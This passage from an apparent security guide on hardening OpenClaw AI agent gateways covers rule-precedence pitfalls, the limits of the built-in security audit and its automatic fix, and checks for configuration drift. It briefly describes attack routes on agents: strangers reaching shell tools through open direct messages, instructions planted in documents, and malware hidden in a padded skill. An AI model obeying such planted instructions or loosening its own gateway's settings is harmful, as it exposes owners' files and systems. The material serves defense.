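Akhond and colleagues conclude that users often compensate for missing or weak safeguards. That is plausible, but some of the advice repeats settings OpenClaw already has, such as read-only folders and approval prompts. People may not know about these settings, or may have set them up incorrectly.

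### Rules on four levels

Besides their penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's design as it stood in February 2026. They found that its rules apply at four levels (the whole gateway, an agent, a session and a tool), with a complex order of precedence. This makes a policy hard to understand and to write correctly. An audit may miss a mistake, because a policy can be valid but not do what the owner intended.

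Suppose the owner lets her brother message her agents but denies him shell access with a global rule. Months later she starts to write a rule for him under one agent and leaves it empty. In OpenClaw, the empty rule replaces the global one, so her brother may now have shell access when he messages that agent. The file is still valid, and she may still believe he is denied the shell.

Eykholt and colleagues based this criticism on the design and didn't watch people configure gateways, so they report no error rate. But the rules haven't become simpler. By November, a tool had to pass up to eight layers.

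OpenClaw's formal verification work doesn't fill the gap either, because its details are unknown. Formal verification means proving that a model of the software obeys stated rules. OpenClaw's documentation refers to this work, but Eykholt and colleagues found that the repository containing it had been removed or withdrawn. In September, the documentation still linked to a page about it.

The IBM team's remedy is to give people ready-made, hardened sandboxes so they don't have to become security experts. Zheng and colleagues offer non-technical users a skill that applies important security settings for them. This is convenient, but an agent that can tighten its own gateway's settings may also be able to loosen them. Once the settings are in place, the owner should remove the skill and any access it needed.

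### What the security audit can detect

OpenClaw's command `openclaw security audit` checks a gateway's settings and file permissions against a list of known mistakes. It rates each finding as information, a warning or critical, and names the setting to change. The separate Trail of Bits audit looked for flaws in OpenClaw's own code.

According to OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* (as of September 2026), the audit's checks include who can message the agent, which tools they could reach, how the gateway is exposed to the network, and whether other accounts on the machine can read its files. Some checks compare two settings that look harmless separately. For example, the audit warns when the container settings are filled in but the sandbox is off, or when one agent's profile overrides a strict global one. The audit therefore catches some of the kinds of mistake that Eykholt and colleagues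 worry about.

It can't know what the owner intended:

| The audit can detect | It can't tell |
|---|---|
| Several people's direct messages share a session | Whether those people mind |
| The list for elevated execution has more than 25 entries | Whether someone on the list has left the firm |
| The gateway's token is short | Whether someone has copied a long one |
| A plugin's version isn't pinned | Whether anybody still uses the plugin |
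| The gateway's files are in a folder synced to Dropbox or iCloud | Who else can open that cloud account |

The audit also works like a denylist, because it can report only mistakes that its developers thought of, so a gateway with no findings may still have others. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* (as of November 2026) lists no check for the brother's empty rule, although the list isn't exhaustive.

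A finding also doesn't always mean that something is wrong. OpenClaw describes its warning about running commands in full mode as a comment on the general setup, not proof of a bug. Operators can suppress findings they have decided to accept. The report then notes that suppressions are active, and anyone who inherits a gateway should look for that note before trusting a short report.

Adding `--deep` makes the command contact the running gateway and scan the code of plugins and skills. The scan covers up to 500 source files for each plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB. These limits are sensible on a laptop, but malware can hide in large files, as it did in the skill with 22 MB of padding. If the report shows that a scan was cut short, the owner should look at the unchecked files herself or remove the skill.

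### What the automatic fix changes

The `--fix` option changes much less than its name suggests. According to OpenClaw's September description, it switched open group policies to allowlists and restricted the gateway's files and folders to the account that owns them. In July it also re-enabled redaction of sensitive data in logs, but the September description doesn't mention this.

The November catalogue is even narrower, marking 15 checks as automatically fixable, all of which concern file permissions. It may just omit the change to group policies, so an owner who relies on that change should check afterwards that it was made.

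The command leaves everything else to the owner. According to the catalogue, it doesn't repair a gateway that accepts remote connections without a login, replace a weak token, or turn on a sandbox that somebody forgot to enable. This limit is reasonable, because a program can't determine which tools an agent needs or whether a remote connection is the owner's only way in.

Even the small changes can interrupt work. If the command switches a group policy from open to allowlist and the list is empty, the agent stops answering in every group. An owner who doesn't expect this might switch the policy back to open instead of adding the one group she needs to the list. It is better to run the audit without `--fix` first, read the findings, and write the allowlist before changing the policy.

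### Why "open" with tools comes first

OpenClaw tells operators to deal first with anything that is open to everyone and has tools, then with network exposure, remote control of browsers, file permissions, plugins and finally the choice of model.

Suppose the owner opens direct messages so customers can ask about her opening hours, but forgets that the agent still has the coding profile. Anyone who finds the bot can now ask it to list her files or run a program. They don't need a password, a software flaw or a prompt injection, because the gateway's settings allow these requests. An exposed dashboard is also dangerous, but it usually requires a login.

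The audit checks for open access and powerful tools in combination, because either might be fine without the other. An open bot that can only recite opening hours can do little damage, and a shell may be acceptable on an agent that only the owner can message. According to OpenClaw, the audit reports a critical finding when people in open chats can reach elevated execution or the tools for updates, scheduled jobs and plugins. If they can reach the shell, it reports at least a warning, which becomes critical when an agent runs commands in full mode.

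OpenClaw advises closing direct messages to strangers before restricting the agent's tools. This takes one setting and cuts strangers off from every tool at once. Working out which tools the agent needs may take an afternoon, and anyone could write to it during that time if direct messages were still open.

Shan and colleagues found that changing the model cut successful attacks from 39 to 8. The model still comes last because their test started with a request that had already got past any sender check. A better model and a shorter tool list both help against attacks that place instructions in a document the owner asks the agent to read.

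### Checks that catch drift

A safe gateway may become unsafe over time as people add tools and forget to remove them, colleagues leave, and updates change the defaults. In May 2026, OpenClaw advised running the audit regularly, especially after changing the configuration or exposing the gateway to a network, but some problems need other checks.

The owner can print the policy that applies by running `openclaw sandbox explain`. It shows the sandbox mode, the remaining tools, and whether the sandbox's tool rules come from the agent, the global settings or OpenClaw's defaults, which is useful when several levels interact. She can also check a single session. With `--json`, she can save the output while everything is working and compare it with a later copy. The list from `/tools` is worth saving too, since the sandbox command doesn't cover everything.

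Two gateways on the same version can behave differently, so reading the documentation isn't enough to tell how a particular one behaves. In July, OpenClaw's local setup program gave each sender on each channel a separate session unless the owner had already chosen otherwise. A handwritten configuration that omitted the session setting put everyone's direct messages in one session.

Commands may also run somewhere the owner doesn't expect. The setting `tools.exec.host` now defaults to "auto", which runs commands on the host if the sandbox is off. An owner who expects commands to stay in a container can set it to "sandbox", so that if the sandbox is off, commands fail and she finds out immediately.

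The owner can test the restrictions by sending the agent a harmless message from a borrowed phone whose account she has never approved. Under the pairing policy, the phone should receive only a code. Under the allowlist policy, it should receive no answer. She can then use the same account to mention the agent in a group whose sender allowlist doesn't include that account, and the agent should stay silent.

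A test of the sender check has failed if the model writes a refusal, because the message got past the check. A more persuasive message might get a different answer.

Repeating the test can be confusing because OpenClaw doesn't send another code while the first request is pending. The owner should reject the request after the test so that nobody approves it by mistake.

She should run a similar test from an account with limited rights, such as her brother's. If he is allowed to use the `/tools` command, running it there would show that the empty rule restored his access to the shell.

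An upgrade can widen a default, as happened with session visibility, or rename a tool that the owner had denied. Auditing before and after each upgrade makes such changes easier to notice.

New versions can add checks, so a new finding after an upgrade doesn't always mean that the upgrade made the gateway less safe. The November catalogue includes a check for an outdated version of Node, the software that runs OpenClaw. This check examines the copy of Node that runs the audit, so an owner whose gateway uses a different copy has to update that copy too.

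The owner should review the approved senders, paired devices, plugins and MCP servers, and remove any that nobody uses or that she can't explain. In July, OpenClaw stored approvals made through pairing in files separate from `openclaw.json` and combined them with the configured allowlist, so a former colleague could keep access without appearing in the main configuration. She should therefore check the stored approvals as well as the pairing requests that `openclaw pairing list` shows for a channel.

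The audit catches some leftover permissions. For example, it warns when the plugin allowlist includes a plugin that isn't installed, but it can't detect that a working plugin has gone unused for months.

As the owner removes access, she should also try the five or six jobs she relies on most. If one fails, she can restore only the tool it needs while she still remembers what she changed. This also gives her a small test of how much useful work her restrictions block, which the published tests don't measure.
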